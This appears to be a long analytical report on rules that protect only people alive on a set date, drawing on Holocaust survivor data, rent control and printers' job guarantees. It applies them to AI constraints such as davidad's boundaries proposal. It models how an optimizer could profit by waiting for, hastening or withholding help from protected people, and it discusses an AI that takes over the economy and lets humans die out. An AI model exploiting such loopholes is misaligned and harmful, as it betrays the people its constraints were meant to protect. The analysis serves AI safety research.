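Age only partly explains why survivor numbers are expected to fall faster in some regions than in others. Survivors in the former Soviet Union have a median age of 86, a year below those in Western Europe. Yet the Claims Conference expects their number to fall by just over 50 per cent in five years, compared with about 35 per cent in Western Europe. A rule that protected both groups equally would run out of people to protect in the former Soviet Union well before it did in Western Europe.

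Over decades of negotiation with Germany, the Claims Conference widened the definition of a Holocaust survivor to include, among others, Jews who were persecuted in North Africa and those whose mothers were pregnant with them at the time. Israel's count for 2025 was 123,715, compared with the Claims Conference's figure of 110,100 for the country, because Israel also recognizes other victims of wartime antisemitism, such as Jews who lived in Iraq. These broader definitions entitled more people to help without adding anyone to the historical group. Membership under a snapshot rule can grow in the same way if an authority reinterprets who belonged to the group on the date the rule was issued.

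Keeping track of who is alive takes work. Pensioners have to prove each year that they are living, but people who had received a single payment often lost contact with the organization for years or decades. It had to estimate how many of them were still alive from general mortality rates. That changed after 2021, when new annual payments put it in direct contact with more than 200,000 survivors. Without such contact, the register for a snapshot rule could soon include many people who had died.

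The cost of protecting a group can rise even as the group shrinks. The Claims Conference increased its social welfare allocations from $425.8 million in 2017 to about $1 billion in 2025, although the number of Holocaust survivors was falling. Survivors who had managed alone began to need care, those already receiving it needed more, and prices rose.

### Coverage is the share older than the rule

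The size of the cohort does not by itself give coverage, which also depends on how many successors have arrived. In a population without migration, where everyone enters by birth, there is a shortcut. A person alive *t* years after the date of issue was alive on that date exactly if she is now at least *t* years old. Therefore:

coverage after *t* years = share of the living who are older than *t*

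Coverage is the share of the population that is older than the rule. In the village of ten, only the child born in June is younger than the rule, so coverage is 90 per cent, as found earlier.

The identity does not include death rates because the age distribution already reflects them, so an inspector needs only a current census by age. The cohort becomes a minority once the rule is older than the population's current median age. A rule made 35 years ago still covers most people in a country with a median age of 40, but only a minority where the median is 20, provided that few people have moved in or out. The identity does not hold when many people migrate, because a 40-year-old who arrived last year is older than the rule but was not on the list.

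Coverage, the share of the living population that is protected, depends on births as well as on deaths in the cohort. It stays at 100 per cent until the last member dies if there are no births, but many births can make it fall sharply even when hardly anyone in the cohort has died. With a constant hazard λ and a population that grows at a constant rate g, the cohort shrinks as e^(−λt) and coverage falls as e^(−(λ+g)t). For example, if a population of programs doubles every year and half of the remaining original programs disappear every year, 1 in 32 of the originals is left after five years, and they make up 1 in 1,024 of the programs then running.

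### Everyone alive in 2025

The world as a whole has no migration, so the identity applies to a rule that protected everyone alive in 2025. The United Nations (2024), in a release on its *World Population Prospects 2024*, expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 9.7 billion in 2050 and 10.2 billion in 2075, peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and then fall to about 10.2 billion by 2100.

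The estimates in this table were calculated for this report by subtracting the people born since 2025 from those totals. The calculation assumes 132 million births a year until 2050, roughly the present number, then a steady decline to 110 million in 2100. It also assumes that 96 per cent of those born since 2025 will be alive in 2050, 95 per cent in 2075 and 94 per cent in 2100.

| Year | World population | Successors | Protected cohort | Coverage |
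|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 9.7 billion | 3.2 billion | 6.5 billion | 67% |
| 2075 | 10.2 billion | 6.1 billion | 4.1 billion | 40% |
| 2100 | 10.2 billion | 8.8 billion | 1.4 billion | 14% |

The figure for 2100 is the least certain because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If 93 rather than 94 per cent of the successors were alive then, the cohort would be larger by more than 90 million. The world's population in 2100 is also a forecast, and the UN now expects 700 million fewer people than it did a decade earlier.

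On the same assumptions, coverage falls below half in about 2065. The median age, now about 31, provides a check. If it rises evenly to 42 by 2100, the age of the rule will overtake it in 2061. The median will probably rise faster in the earlier decades, which would make that date a little later. Neither method can narrow the estimate further than the early to middle 2060s.

The rule will start to protect only a minority of living people around 2065, when about five billion members of the cohort will still be alive. The cohort will not have halved until about a decade later, around 2075. The longest human life on record lasted 122 years, so unless somebody breaks that record by a wide margin, the rule will protect nobody after about 2150.

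### Longer lives

The effect of life extension on these curves would depend heavily on how it changed the hazard. Under Gompertz's law, halving the risk of death at every age would only give each person the current risk of someone eight years younger. In the earlier example, the half-life of a group of 65-year-olds would rise from about 22 years to about 30. Each later halving would still take less time than the one before.

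If a treatment stopped the hazard of death from rising with age, a group of people would shrink in the same pattern as a group of corporations. At a constant hazard of 1 per cent a year, the half-life would be 69 years. If the treatment held everybody at 0.1 per cent, about the risk at age 38, the half-life would be almost 700 years, and a cohort of 8.2 billion would take more than twenty thousand years to shrink to one person. A snapshot rule that its drafter expected to expire within a long lifetime would then last far longer.

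Coverage would change much less, because people who live longer still have children. Suppose nobody died after 2025 and births followed the same path as in the table. The cohort would stay at 8.2 billion, but successors would outnumber it from about 2090. Ending death would therefore delay the loss of the majority by only about 25 years. Keeping coverage high for longer would also require people to have far fewer children.

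## Waiting for the protected to die

An optimizer can use survival curves to work out how long a snapshot rule will constrain it. Suppose a company plans a quarry whose dust would injure anyone living in the village. The company can obey the village's snapshot rule fully and still gain each time a listed villager dies.

### Waiting, withholding help and hastening departure

The company could wait until the last listed villager has died and then open the quarry. It would harm nobody, and it would gain from deaths that would have happened anyway. It could also withhold help that the rule does not require, such as a medicine that would keep the villagers alive for longer, and so gain from deaths it could have prevented. Or it could cause the villagers to leave sooner by means that the rule permits, such as by paying them to move away or by buying the only shop and closing it.

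davidad's boundary proposal permits waiting and a good deal of withholding. On cancer, the explanation reprinted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* goes further than saying that the rule would not prevent these deaths: using the system to prevent them would conflict with preserving the patient's boundary. A patient's consent presumably removes the conflict, but it does not oblige anyone to offer treatment. davidad's plan leaves out most of ethics deliberately, but the omission becomes more dangerous if the system that could offer the treatment would also gain from the patient's death.

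On davidad's view, someone can also hasten a death without violating the victim's boundaries, for instance by destroying their food sources. A commenter under the post *Protecting agent boundaries* made the same point about emptying the local supermarkets and blocking out the sun. The post's author partly agreed, replying that emptying the shops probably violates the farmer's boundary, if not the customer's, and that blocking the sun could also count as a violation. But even if emptying the shops violates the farmer's boundary, the rule would protect the customers only by accident.

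In a comment under the compilation, Roman Leventov described an AI system that automates the entire economy and waits until people have lost the ability to run civilization themselves. It then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive, and they die out. Leventov thought this would count as respecting their boundaries but would still be "an evil treacherous turn".

The system hastens people's deaths when it takes over the economy and later stops helping them, because they could have survived without its help if it had never taken over. The last step on its own looks like withholding. A rule that compares each act separately with doing nothing would stop an optimizer from throwing a rescued villager back into the river, but it would miss this harm, because at the last step the system does nothing.

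The compilation's author answered that an AI system that promised to support people and then broke the agreement would be stealing from them. People plan around promises made to them, so withdrawing a promise takes something away. This answer requires an actual promise, and a promise made only to people alive at the time has the same problem as the rule. The system could support all of them until they died and then abandon their grandchildren, who would be just as dependent but would have no agreement to enforce.

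### What attrition is worth to an optimizer

The following model is this report's own. It assumes that:

- respecting the whole cohort costs the optimizer v a year at first, and this cost falls in proportion to the number of members left;
- members leave at a constant rate λ, and the optimizer owes nothing to successors;
- the rule never changes;
- the optimizer discounts the future at a rate ρ, so that at 5 per cent a year, a cost due next year counts for about 5 per cent less than the same cost today.

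After t years the annual cost is v·e^(−λt), and discounting reduces its weight to v·e^(−(ρ+λ)t). Adding up all future years gives the total:

total cost = ∫₀^∞ v·e^(−(ρ+λ)t) dt = v / (ρ + λ)

If nobody ever left the cohort, λ would be zero and the total would be v/ρ. An optimizer therefore loses ρ/(ρ + λ) times as much under a snapshot rule as under a permanent rule. With a half-life of 40 years, λ is about 1.73 per cent a year. If the optimizer discounts at 5 per cent a year, its loss under the snapshot rule is 74 per cent of its loss under a permanent rule. That share falls to 37 per cent at a discount rate of 1 per cent, and to 5.5 per cent at a rate of 0.1 per cent. A patient optimizer gains most from attrition because it gives more weight to distant centuries, when a permanent rule would still bind it and the snapshot rule would not.

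People do not die at a constant rate, but this makes little difference to the result. The second column of figures in the table replaces the constant rate with the earlier forecast for everyone alive in 2025, assuming that about 1 per cent of them reach 2125.

The assumption of proportional costs matters more. Dust from the quarry may reach every house, in which case the company cannot open a tenth of the quarry each time one of ten villagers dies. If the full cost continues until the last death, at time T, the total is v(1 − e^(−ρT))/ρ. In the last column, T is 125 years from the date of issue, about when the last member of the 2025 cohort would die.

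| Discount rate | Constant half-life of 40 years | Everyone alive in 2025 | No relief for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 37% | 37% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 5% | 12% |

*Total cost of a snapshot rule as a share of the cost of a permanent rule.*

In all three versions the optimizer saves something without doing anything to the cohort, but it can save more by raising λ, the rate of loss. In the proportional model, a small increase Δλ saves about v·Δλ/(ρ + λ)². Doubling λ, which cuts the half-life from 40 years to 20, reduces the total cost by about 20 per cent at a discount rate of 5 per cent, 39 per cent at 1 per cent and 49 per cent at 0.1 per cent. More patient optimizers therefore have a stronger motive both to wait for departures and to hasten them.

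In the model, the most worth paying for one member to leave is also 1/(ρ + λ) times the annual cost of respecting that member. This is about 15 years of that cost at a discount rate of 5 per cent, and 37 years at 1 per cent. An optimizer can offer the money openly as a buyout or spend it on making the member's life unpleasant.

If the optimizer must forgo all of v until the last protected person dies or leaves, it gains nothing from an earlier departure unless that brings the last one closer. The last departure releases all of v. In a village of ten, that departure is worth ten times what it would be if the amount forgone fell in proportion to the number of protected people remaining. The pressure would then fall on someone who is probably old and has no allies left in the cohort.

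Attrition can also lead an optimizer to delay help that it would otherwise give at once. Suppose that the company may open the quarry as soon as it has rehoused every surviving member of the cohort out of range of the dust. Rehousing everyone now costs 100 units, and the cost falls as members die. The quarry earns 2 units a year for ever, which is worth 200 units at a discount rate of 1 per cent. If the cost never fell, the company would rehouse everyone immediately, for a net gain of 100. If the cohort has a half-life of 40 years, the company does best to wait about 18 years. Rehousing the survivors then costs 73 units, and the net gain, discounted to today, is 106. The delay increases the company's gain by 6 per cent, and more than a quarter of the cohort die before anyone offers them a new home.

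### New York's rent-controlled apartments

A landlord with protected tenants is in a similar position if the protection ends when they leave. Rent control is the older and stricter of New York City's two main systems of rent regulation, and covers far fewer homes than the other, rent stabilization. In 1971 the state legislature decided that an apartment would leave rent control once its tenants voluntarily moved out. The City of New York's *2021 New York City Housing and Vacancy Survey* describes controlled apartments as generally those where the occupants "or their successors" have lived continuously since before 1 July 1971. "Successors" here means people who take over a tenancy, such as a relative who already lived there. They are more like the original tenants than like unprotected newcomers, and they slow attrition by keeping tenancies going.

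The number of rent-controlled apartments in New York City had fallen from over one million to fewer than 22,000 since 1971, according to the New York City Rent Guidelines Board's *Changes to the Rent Stabilized Housing Stock in NYC in 2018* (2019). The city counted 21,751 controlled households in 2017, 1 per cent of its renters, and the 2021 survey found 16,400. The Board's *Changes to the Rent Stabilized Housing Stock in NYC in 2025* (2026) gives a later figure of roughly 24,020. Because this group is essentially closed, the apparent increase probably comes from sampling error or a change in method.

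A fall from one million tenancies in 1971 to 21,751 in 2017 implies a loss of about 8 per cent a year and a half-life of a little over eight years. Deaths alone would reduce the number far more slowly, but tenants also move house, and owners take some buildings out of the system by converting or demolishing them. A landlord who did nothing could still expect half of these tenancies to end within a decade, so the steady loss does not show that landlords drove anyone out.

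Before 2019, when a tenant left a rent-controlled apartment, it became rent-stabilized if it was in a rental building with at least six apartments and the new tenant's lawful rent was below a threshold, most recently $2,774.76 a month. Otherwise it was no longer regulated. From 1993, under a similar provision called high-rent vacancy deregulation, a stabilized apartment permanently lost its protection if its lawful rent had reached the threshold when the tenant left.

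Between 1994 and 2019, owners registered at least 170,386 apartments as deregulated in this way after the tenant left. The 4,628 registered in 2018 made up 62 per cent of all apartments recorded as leaving stabilization that year. Another provision allowed owners to deregulate an expensive apartment while the tenant was still living there, if the household's income was high enough. It accounted for only 6,662 apartments over the whole period, partly because few tenants met the income test.

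In 2019 the state abolished both provisions. It also required that a controlled apartment in a rental building with six or more apartments become stabilized when vacated, regardless of the rent. This happened to 229 apartments in 2025. Controlled tenancies continue to disappear, but a landlord who outlasts one gains only the difference between strict and milder regulation. In the model, the annual cost of respecting a tenant falls after she leaves, but not to zero, so there is less to gain from her departure.

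Critics of the 2019 law have proposed bringing back vacancy decontrol, which would let landlords charge market rents once a tenant leaves. The New York City Comptroller's *Accurately Assessing and Effectively Addressing Vacancies in NYCs Rent Stabilized Housing Stock* opposes the idea and finds no evidence that the law increased vacancies. The number of stabilized apartments that were empty but not available for rent fell from 42,860 in 2021 to 26,310 in 2023. This comparison is weak evidence of the law's effect because it starts two years after the change and during the pandemic, but it does count against the claim that owners have been keeping more and more apartments empty since then.

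The state left the incentive in place for some buildings. Developers who began certain tax-subsidized buildings between 2016 and mid-2022 can still deregulate their market-rate apartments when they become vacant if the rent has reached a threshold, which was $3,123.69 a month in 2025. The Rent Guidelines Board says that apartments deregulated this way make up most of its "other" losses, which totaled 7,523 apartments in 2025.

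### Evictions and withdrawals in San Francisco

San Francisco offers better evidence on whether landlords hasten departures. The city limits annual rent increases for sitting tenants to 60 per cent of inflation, but lets landlords set a new rent when a tenant leaves. Landlords can evict tenants only for approved reasons. The Cato Institute's *Rational Eviction* explains that landlords under such a system have an incentive to make tenants move, because each departure lets them return to market rent.

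Asquith (2019), in *Do Rent Increases Reduce the Housing Supply Under Rent Control?*, tested how landlords respond when this incentive becomes stronger. Private commuter shuttles had begun serving parts of the city, and each new stop raised the value of nearby housing. Asquith compared landlords' behaviour between 2003 and 2013 across neighbourhoods where prices rose by different amounts. If landlords were evicting tenants to reset rents, such evictions should have increased near the new stops.

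They became less common there. Landlords instead filed more applications to take their property off the rental market, which California's Ellis Act allows if the owner evicts everyone in the building. Asquith (2019) explains in *Rent Control* that owners of smaller buildings could also remove a single apartment by saying that a relative needed to move in. Both routes were expensive because the owner had to pay relocation fees and then leave the apartment empty or occupied by family for at least three years. In *Housing Supply Dynamics under Rent Control* (2019), Asquith also found that small landlords were 54 per cent more likely to make a first application to convert their building to condominiums when condominium prices rose by 5.4 per cent.

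As with the quarry that cannot open until the last villager has gone, a landlord who wants to empty a building gains far more from removing the last tenant than from removing any earlier one. Asquith also found that when policies made withdrawal harder, landlords evicted more tenants for alleged faults such as unpaid rent, so the policies seem to have pushed some landlords from one permitted route to another.

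The evidence on individual evictions is mixed. Other economists studying San Francisco have concluded that landlords who stay in the rental market do use evictions to get around rent control. Asquith's results show how landlords reacted to a rise in local prices, so they do not rule out that evictions are higher under rent control whether or not prices are rising.

Rent control can also slow attrition by giving tenants a reason to stay. In 1994, San Francisco ended its rent control exemption for buildings with four or fewer apartments, except those built after 1980. Diamond, McQuade and Qian, in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, compared tenants and owners in the newly controlled buildings with those in similar buildings that remained exempt. Tenants in the controlled buildings were 10 to 20 per cent more likely to stay at their 1994 address. 48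 Hills, a San Francisco news site, quotes the study's finding that nearly all the tenants whom rent control persuaded to stay would otherwise have left the city.

Owners responded by cutting the supply of rental housing in the affected buildings by 15 per cent, mainly by selling to owner-occupiers and redeveloping. Diamond and colleagues estimated that this raised rents across the city by 5.1 per cent and cost tenants $2.9 billion in present value. Future residents bore 42 per cent of that cost, or about $1.2 billion, although most of them had no say in the change. In the version that 48 Hills reported on, rents rose by 7 per cent and renters lost $5 billion in total, so the size of the effect depends considerably on the method. Microeconomic Insights' *Who benefits from rent control?* reports the researchers' view that the policy also brought in richer residents and so contributed to gentrification.

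In the model, the tenants' decision to stay lowers λ and raises the total cost of respecting their protection. A landlord who had expected to wait a few years may then find it more profitable to leave the market. By keeping tenants in place, a strong protection can therefore encourage landlords to hasten the end of protected tenancies, unless the rule also restricts how landlords can leave the market.

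### Jobs for life at New York newspapers

In 1974 a group of New York printers openly accepted attrition and received something in return. Freeman (2021), in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, a history of how the city's unions responded to the loss of manual work, writes that the printers' union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, could effectively veto new typesetting machines. In the winter of 1962–63 its members went on strike for 114 days, partly over automation, and won strict limits on a machine-readable tape that did some of their work.

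By 1974 their position was much weaker. During a dispute that year, managers at the *Daily News* produced the paper without them, and according to History of Information, it could print two million copies a day with every printer on strike. After an eighteen-day lockout, the union's leader, Bertram Powers, nevertheless obtained an eleven-year contract with the *Daily News* and *The New York Times* that guaranteed jobs for life. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* puts the number of protected employees and full-time substitutes at 1,785, including 810 at the *Times*.

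The guarantee was a snapshot rule because it covered only printers who already worked for the papers. In exchange, the publishers gained an unlimited right to automate, to ignore seniority when assigning and retraining workers, to abolish old work rules and to let the workforce shrink by attrition. To shrink it faster, they paid a $2,500 bonus to each printer who agreed to retire and offered every worker six months of paid leave. According to Time's *New York Goes Modern*, the members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41.

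On 2 July 1978, the *Times* published its last issue produced on Linotype machines, which cast lines of type in hot metal. Within a few years, Freeman writes, the composing rooms had become "ghost towns". The international union survived only by merging with the much larger Communications Workers of America. The publishers had kept their promise to the protected printers, but hardly any printing trade was left for successors to enter.

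The printers' contract differs from the village rule because the printers knew about the attrition and bargained over it. They voted, and the publishers paid for permission to automate at once rather than wait until the last printer retired. People who might later have become printers had no vote, though it is hard to say how much they lost. The *Daily News* had already shown that it could publish without printers, so a refusal might have delayed automation by only a few years.

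APWU (2003), an article from the American Postal Workers Union, describes a similar lifetime guarantee at *The Washington Post*, also signed in 1974. The newspaper then had about 1,000 printers for some 700 regular positions. About a fifth of the printers in regular positions took a buyout when the contract was signed, and the company offered more buyouts every two or three years.

A dispute at the *Chicago Sun-Times* shows how an employer can use the terms of such a guarantee to get protected workers to leave sooner. The CWA's *Chicago Sun-Times Printers Win Age Bias Ruling* gives the printers' side. An agreement running until 2004 protected 96 listed printers, who kept their craft wage until they resigned, retired, died, became permanently disabled or gave cause for dismissal. From January 1997 the company could transfer them to other work against their will, as long as it kept paying that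 wage. It announced that it would move 15 of them to door-to-door sales, which it had contracted out, and offered a buyout of $53,104 plus contributions to health insurance. It later extended the scheme to ten more.

At least 15 printers, aged 50 to 74, went into sales, and another 15 took the buyout. Only five moved to platemaking and engraving, which had many more jobs suited to their skills. The company hired younger workers, mostly in their twenties, for the remaining skilled jobs. After an investigation, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that investigates discrimination at work, found reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law against age discrimination, though this was not a court judgment. The agency's district director concluded that the company's actions had ended printers' employment and were intended to do so.

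According to the union, the contract allowed the transfers and the company kept paying the guaranteed wage. The printers had a remedy only because a separate law applied. That law is a tracking rule, because it protects older workers as a class, whoever belongs to it at the time. A drafter who relies on a snapshot rule alone would have to forbid the transfers in advance, along with every other unpleasant treatment an employer might try.

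### Amendment, longer lives and impatience

One objection to the model is that the cohort, or a legislature acting for it, can amend the rule before the optimizer profits from waiting. New York did this in 2019. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody extends the rule to all successors, which restores the full annual cost v for good. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the snapshot's cost then rises from 74 to 81 per cent of a permanent rule's. It rises from 37 to 77 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent, and from 5.5 to 94 per cent at 0.1 per cent. Even this small chance of amendment makes a large difference, and the effect is greatest for patient optimizers because the extension is almost certain to arrive within the period they care about.

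The optimizer also has a reason to prevent any extension, and this usually becomes easier as the cohort shrinks. In 2017 only 1 per cent of New York's renters were controlled tenants, but the 45 per cent who were stabilized tenants also stood to benefit from the 2019 law, so the controlled tenants did not have to secure it alone. Asquith attributes the survival of rent control largely to its current beneficiaries, who are numerous, well organized and aware of what they would lose. A cohort without such allies may have little influence by the time most of its members are gone.

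Amendment can also weaken protection. An optimizer that can credibly threaten to shut down something the protected cohort depends on may not have to wait for its members to die. When the New York Times Company still owned *The Boston Globe*, it sought to end lifetime job guarantees there, saying that the paper could not otherwise survive. Fox News (2015) reported that six of seven unions agreed to cost cuts, but talks with the largest union stalled, mainly over the guarantees. The company had threatened to begin the legal process of closing the paper, though it withdrew the threat at least temporarily.

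Another objection is that people may live much longer, and waiting would then save much less. If a treatment held the risk of death at 0.1 per cent a year, the snapshot would cost 91 per cent as much as a permanent rule at a discount rate of 1 per cent, and 50 per cent as much at a rate of 0.1 per cent.

But the same change gives the optimizer more to gain by withholding the treatment. If it controls the treatment and never releases it, it would save about 54 times the initial annual cost at a discount rate of 1 per cent, and about 445 times at 0.1 per cent. A boundary rule that does not require anyone to cure cancer would presumably not require anyone to release this treatment either. Longer lives therefore reduce the danger only if someone other than the optimizer can provide the treatment, or if the rule includes a duty to help.

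The model partly supports the objection that an impatient optimizer will not wait. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, attrition saves about a quarter of the cost in the proportional case and almost nothing if the full cost continues for 125 years. A company has reason to be impatient because it may not exist for long. With the ten-year half-life typical of listed companies, its risk of disappearing is equivalent to a discount rate of about 7 per cent, and protecting a cohort with a 40-year half-life would then cost it 80 per cent as much as a permanent rule. This argument does not apply to an optimizer that expects to last for centuries and has no preference for early results.

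Impatience can also make an optimizer wait longer. In the quarry example, raising the discount rate from 1 to 5 per cent lengthens the best delay from 18 years to about 70, because the company has a stronger reason to put off the expense of rehousing people. At 5 per cent the quarry is worth only 40 units, so the company would not pay the 100 units it costs to rehouse the whole cohort today.

The New York publishers could have waited for the old workforce to retire, but they wanted to automate at once, so they paid the printers for the right to do so. The printers could sell that right because their union had the authority to release the publishers from the old restrictions. The listed villagers could make a similar bargain with the quarry company only if each of them had the power to consent to the dust or to leave.

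## Favouring successors whom the rule does not cover

A company that only waits for the listed villagers to die does not influence who else is in the population. A more capable optimizer can also influence who is born, built or hired in the meantime, and a snapshot rule protects none of these newcomers. Suppose the quarry company can build artificial workers that feel pain and have wishes of their own, all of whom would be successors.

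The company could *exploit* these workers by sending them into dust that would injure a villager. It could design them to be *easy to satisfy*, content with a dark shed and an hour of electricity a day. Or it could *divert* to them resources it used to provide for the villagers, such as water and clinic places. Exploitation hurts the successors and diversion hurts the cohort, though a rule that does not require anyone to help usually permits diversion. Designing workers to want little may hurt nobody, and it is surprisingly hard to say what would be wrong with it.

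### A four-step argument

The rule permits so much for the following reason:

1. The rule forbids only harm to members of the protected cohort.
2. The optimizer influences who comes to exist.
3. Choosing one successor over another, or no successor at all, need not harm any member of the cohort.
4. The rule therefore places no restriction on that choice, as long as the cohort is unharmed.

An optimizer almost certainly influences who comes to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains why almost any large decision does so. Each person grows from one particular egg and sperm cell, and conception a split second later would very probably have produced somebody else. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who did most to develop the problem, asked how many of us could claim we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. A quarry that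 changes the villagers' working hours will change which children they have.

An optimizer gains little from this kind of influence if it cannot foresee which child will result. To benefit, it needs some control over how many newcomers there are, what they are like or how they live. A company has limited control over the traits of human children, but it can write the specification for its artificial workers.

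Whether the cohort stays unharmed depends on the method. An optimizer whose goal is an empty village might try to prevent all births. If it puts a contraceptive in the water, it alters the villagers' bodies without their consent, which crosses their boundaries and probably also counts as an injury. If it instead persuaded the villagers not to have children, or paid them not to, it would injure nobody.

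A drafter might reply that people who wanted children and had none have been harmed. If harm includes frustrated wishes, the rule forbids the optimizer to keep anyone childless against her will, but still allows it to change what she wants. Even manipulative speech need not count as a leak on Critch's measure of infiltration, because it reaches the listener through her senses.

### Depletion and non-identity

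By definition, any snapshot rule forbids only harm to the cohort. A tracking rule solves only part of the problem, as Parfit's *depletion* case shows. In this case, a community uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. People are slightly better off for the next two centuries, and after that the quality of life is much lower. A tracking rule does not help the victims, because none of them is alive when the community makes its choice.

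Extending the rule to anyone whom an action will later harm raises the *non-identity problem*. If an earlier generation had conserved resources instead of depleting them, that would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so the people living in the depleted world would never have been born. If their lives are worth living, depletion has not made any of them worse off. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, applies the case to climate change. A generation that went on burning fossil fuels could point out, in a document left for people in the twenty-third century, that they would not have existed under a greener policy.

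Most people find this defence unconvincing. Singer retells another of Parfit's cases, in which a pregnant woman refuses a harmless pill that would cure her fetus of a defect. Another woman learns that any child she conceives in the next three months will have the same defect, and refuses to wait. Only the first woman's child could have been born healthy, yet the two refusals seem equally wrong.

The problem depends on comparing a person's life with what it would otherwise have been, and a ban on crossing boundaries needs no such comparison. If buried waste leaks in 2300 and poisons somebody, the poison enters her body even if she owes her existence to the decision to bury it. Some philosophers similarly hold that an act can harm or wrong a person without making her worse off overall. An extended tracking rule about boundaries could therefore forbid burying the waste. It would still permit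 the community to leave its descendants poor, because davidad does not count failing to provide for people as a violation.

### Presentism and necessitarianism

A drafter could also defend the snapshot by arguing that future people's welfare matters less, or not at all. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley calls a view *person-affecting* if the moral importance of someone's welfare depends on when, or in which possible outcomes, that person exists. *Presentism* gives ordinary weight only to people who exist now. *Necessitarianism* gives it only to people who will exist whatever we choose, including future people whose birth does not depend on the choice. Jan Narveson expressed the appeal of such views by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

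A snapshot rule protects fewer people than either presentism or necessitarianism would. In 2100 a presentist would count everyone then alive, whereas a rule made in 2025 would protect only the survivors from 2025. A necessitarian also counts many of the babies due next month. But over centuries the two views give nearly the same results, because almost everyone's birth in the distant future depends on any large decision made now.

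In an online discussion about whether AI systems could obey the law, one participant proposed a constraint on them. It forbade any action that gave a particular person more than a set probability of dying a certain time earlier than if the system had done nothing. A critic objected that almost every action changes who exists, so the system could never act. The proposer then restricted the constraint to people who would be born whether or not the system acted. This made the constraint necessitarian, though the proposer did not endorse necessitarianism as a moral view.

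If the system applies this constraint to each action separately, the constraint protects successors once they exist, because no later action can change the fact that they were born. But if the system evaluates a long plan as a single action, it could create people and kill them within the same plan. The constraint would not apply to them, because they would not have been born if the system had done nothing.

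Person-affecting views also differ on whether one possible future person can be the counterpart of another. In Thornley's example, we can create either Healthy, with a welfare of 100, or Unhealthy, with a welfare of 1. On *narrow* views, they are different people and either choice is permissible. On *wide* views, they are counterparts and we must create Healthy. This relation connects individuals in different possible outcomes, unlike the counterpart relation discussed earlier, which connects individuals at different times.

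The difference becomes important when the possible successors are artificial. *Repugnance and replacement* compares three futures, in which the numbers stand for each individual's lifetime welfare:

| Future | 8 billion people alive now | 1 trillion future humans | Artificial minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| A+ | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10 trillion servants at 1 |
| B | 10, because they die early | never born | 11 trillion at 10,000 |

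Presentism and narrow necessitarianism favour A+ because it is best for the eight billion people already alive. The artificial servants' lives in A+ are barely worth living, but these views give no weight to improving them. Wide views match each future human with a much happier artificial mind, so they usually favour B, in which the artificial minds kill and replace the humans.

A snapshot rule against killing would forbid B but permit A+ and a slower version of B, in which the eight billion die naturally and artificial minds then take over. The rule does not rank the futures it permits, so the outcome depends on the optimizer's own goal.

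Thornley rejects person-affecting views, partly because of cases in which one person splits into several. He argues that in such cases the views either run into the problems they were meant to avoid, such as a duty to make great sacrifices to add many lives barely worth living, or abandon the spirit of the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, he argues separately that non-identity leads every version into trouble. If he is right, a drafter cannot defend the snapshot by saying that successors matter less, but could still defend it as easier to check or harder to manipulate.

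### Killing and replacing

In 1896 the British essayist Leslie Stephen argued that pigs have a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, since without it there would be no pigs. Singer calls this the *replaceability argument*, which holds that killing an animal is acceptable if another takes its place and has a life as pleasant as the first would have had. The argument follows from the "total" view, on which we should maximize all welfare, including that of beings we bring into existence, but not from what Singer calls the "prior existence" view, which is necessitarian.

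A snapshot rule against killing stops an optimizer from treating the cohort as replaceable. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues for training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. One purpose is to prevent an AI from replacing humans with a much larger number of other beings. But if the constraint is a snapshot rule, it leaves the AI free to kill and replace successors.

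Singer shows how uncomfortable replaceability becomes when the victims are human. In his example, parents can order a clone of each newborn as a future organ donor. Engineers alter the clones as embryos so that their minds never develop beyond infancy. The clones live happily until surgeons kill them painlessly, and the money from their organs pays to rear the next generation. If the clones are successors, the scheme exploits successors who are designed to need little and who cannot understand what will happen to them.

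Singer thinks that merely conscious beings may be replaceable, but not self-aware beings who want to go on living. Killing a self-aware being frustrates that wish, and satisfying a newcomer's wishes does not make up for it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that anyone who adds up satisfied preferences must allow new preferences to outweigh old ones. Singer answers that we have a reason to give thirsty people water, but no reason to make people thirsty so that we can give them water. On his "debit" model, creating a wish counts as a negative, which satisfying the wish only cancels. Leslie Francis, commenting on the chapter, replied that a utilitarian must still explain why large enough gains to others could not outweigh the negative of an unsatisfied wish.

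On the debit model, an optimizer that tries to satisfy preferences gains nothing by mass-producing contented workers. But if it will build workers anyway, the model favours those with the fewest unsatisfied preferences, who are likely to be those who want least. Singer admits that the model alone also implies that it would have been better if nobody had been born, since everyone has some unsatisfied preferences. He therefore adds values that do not depend on preferences, such as love, knowledge or friendship. These give a reason to object to a world of artificial workers who are perfectly satisfied with a dark shed.

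An optimizer that owes successors nothing has little reason to make them easy to please, unless contented workers are more productive. It has more reason to do so when it must look after them, either because its goal includes their welfare or because a tracking rule protects them. Replacing a snapshot with a tracking rule may therefore reduce exploitation but encourage the optimizer to create beings that can be protected with very few resources.

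### Dying out without killing

The optimizer that talks the villagers out of having children will eventually empty the village without breaking the rule. Philosophers disagree about whether this wrongs anyone. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in her 2017 article *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, starts from the theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles nobody could reasonably reject. On her approach, people who will never exist have no standing to reject a principle, so extinction is not wrong if the living choose childlessness freely and suffer nothing from it.

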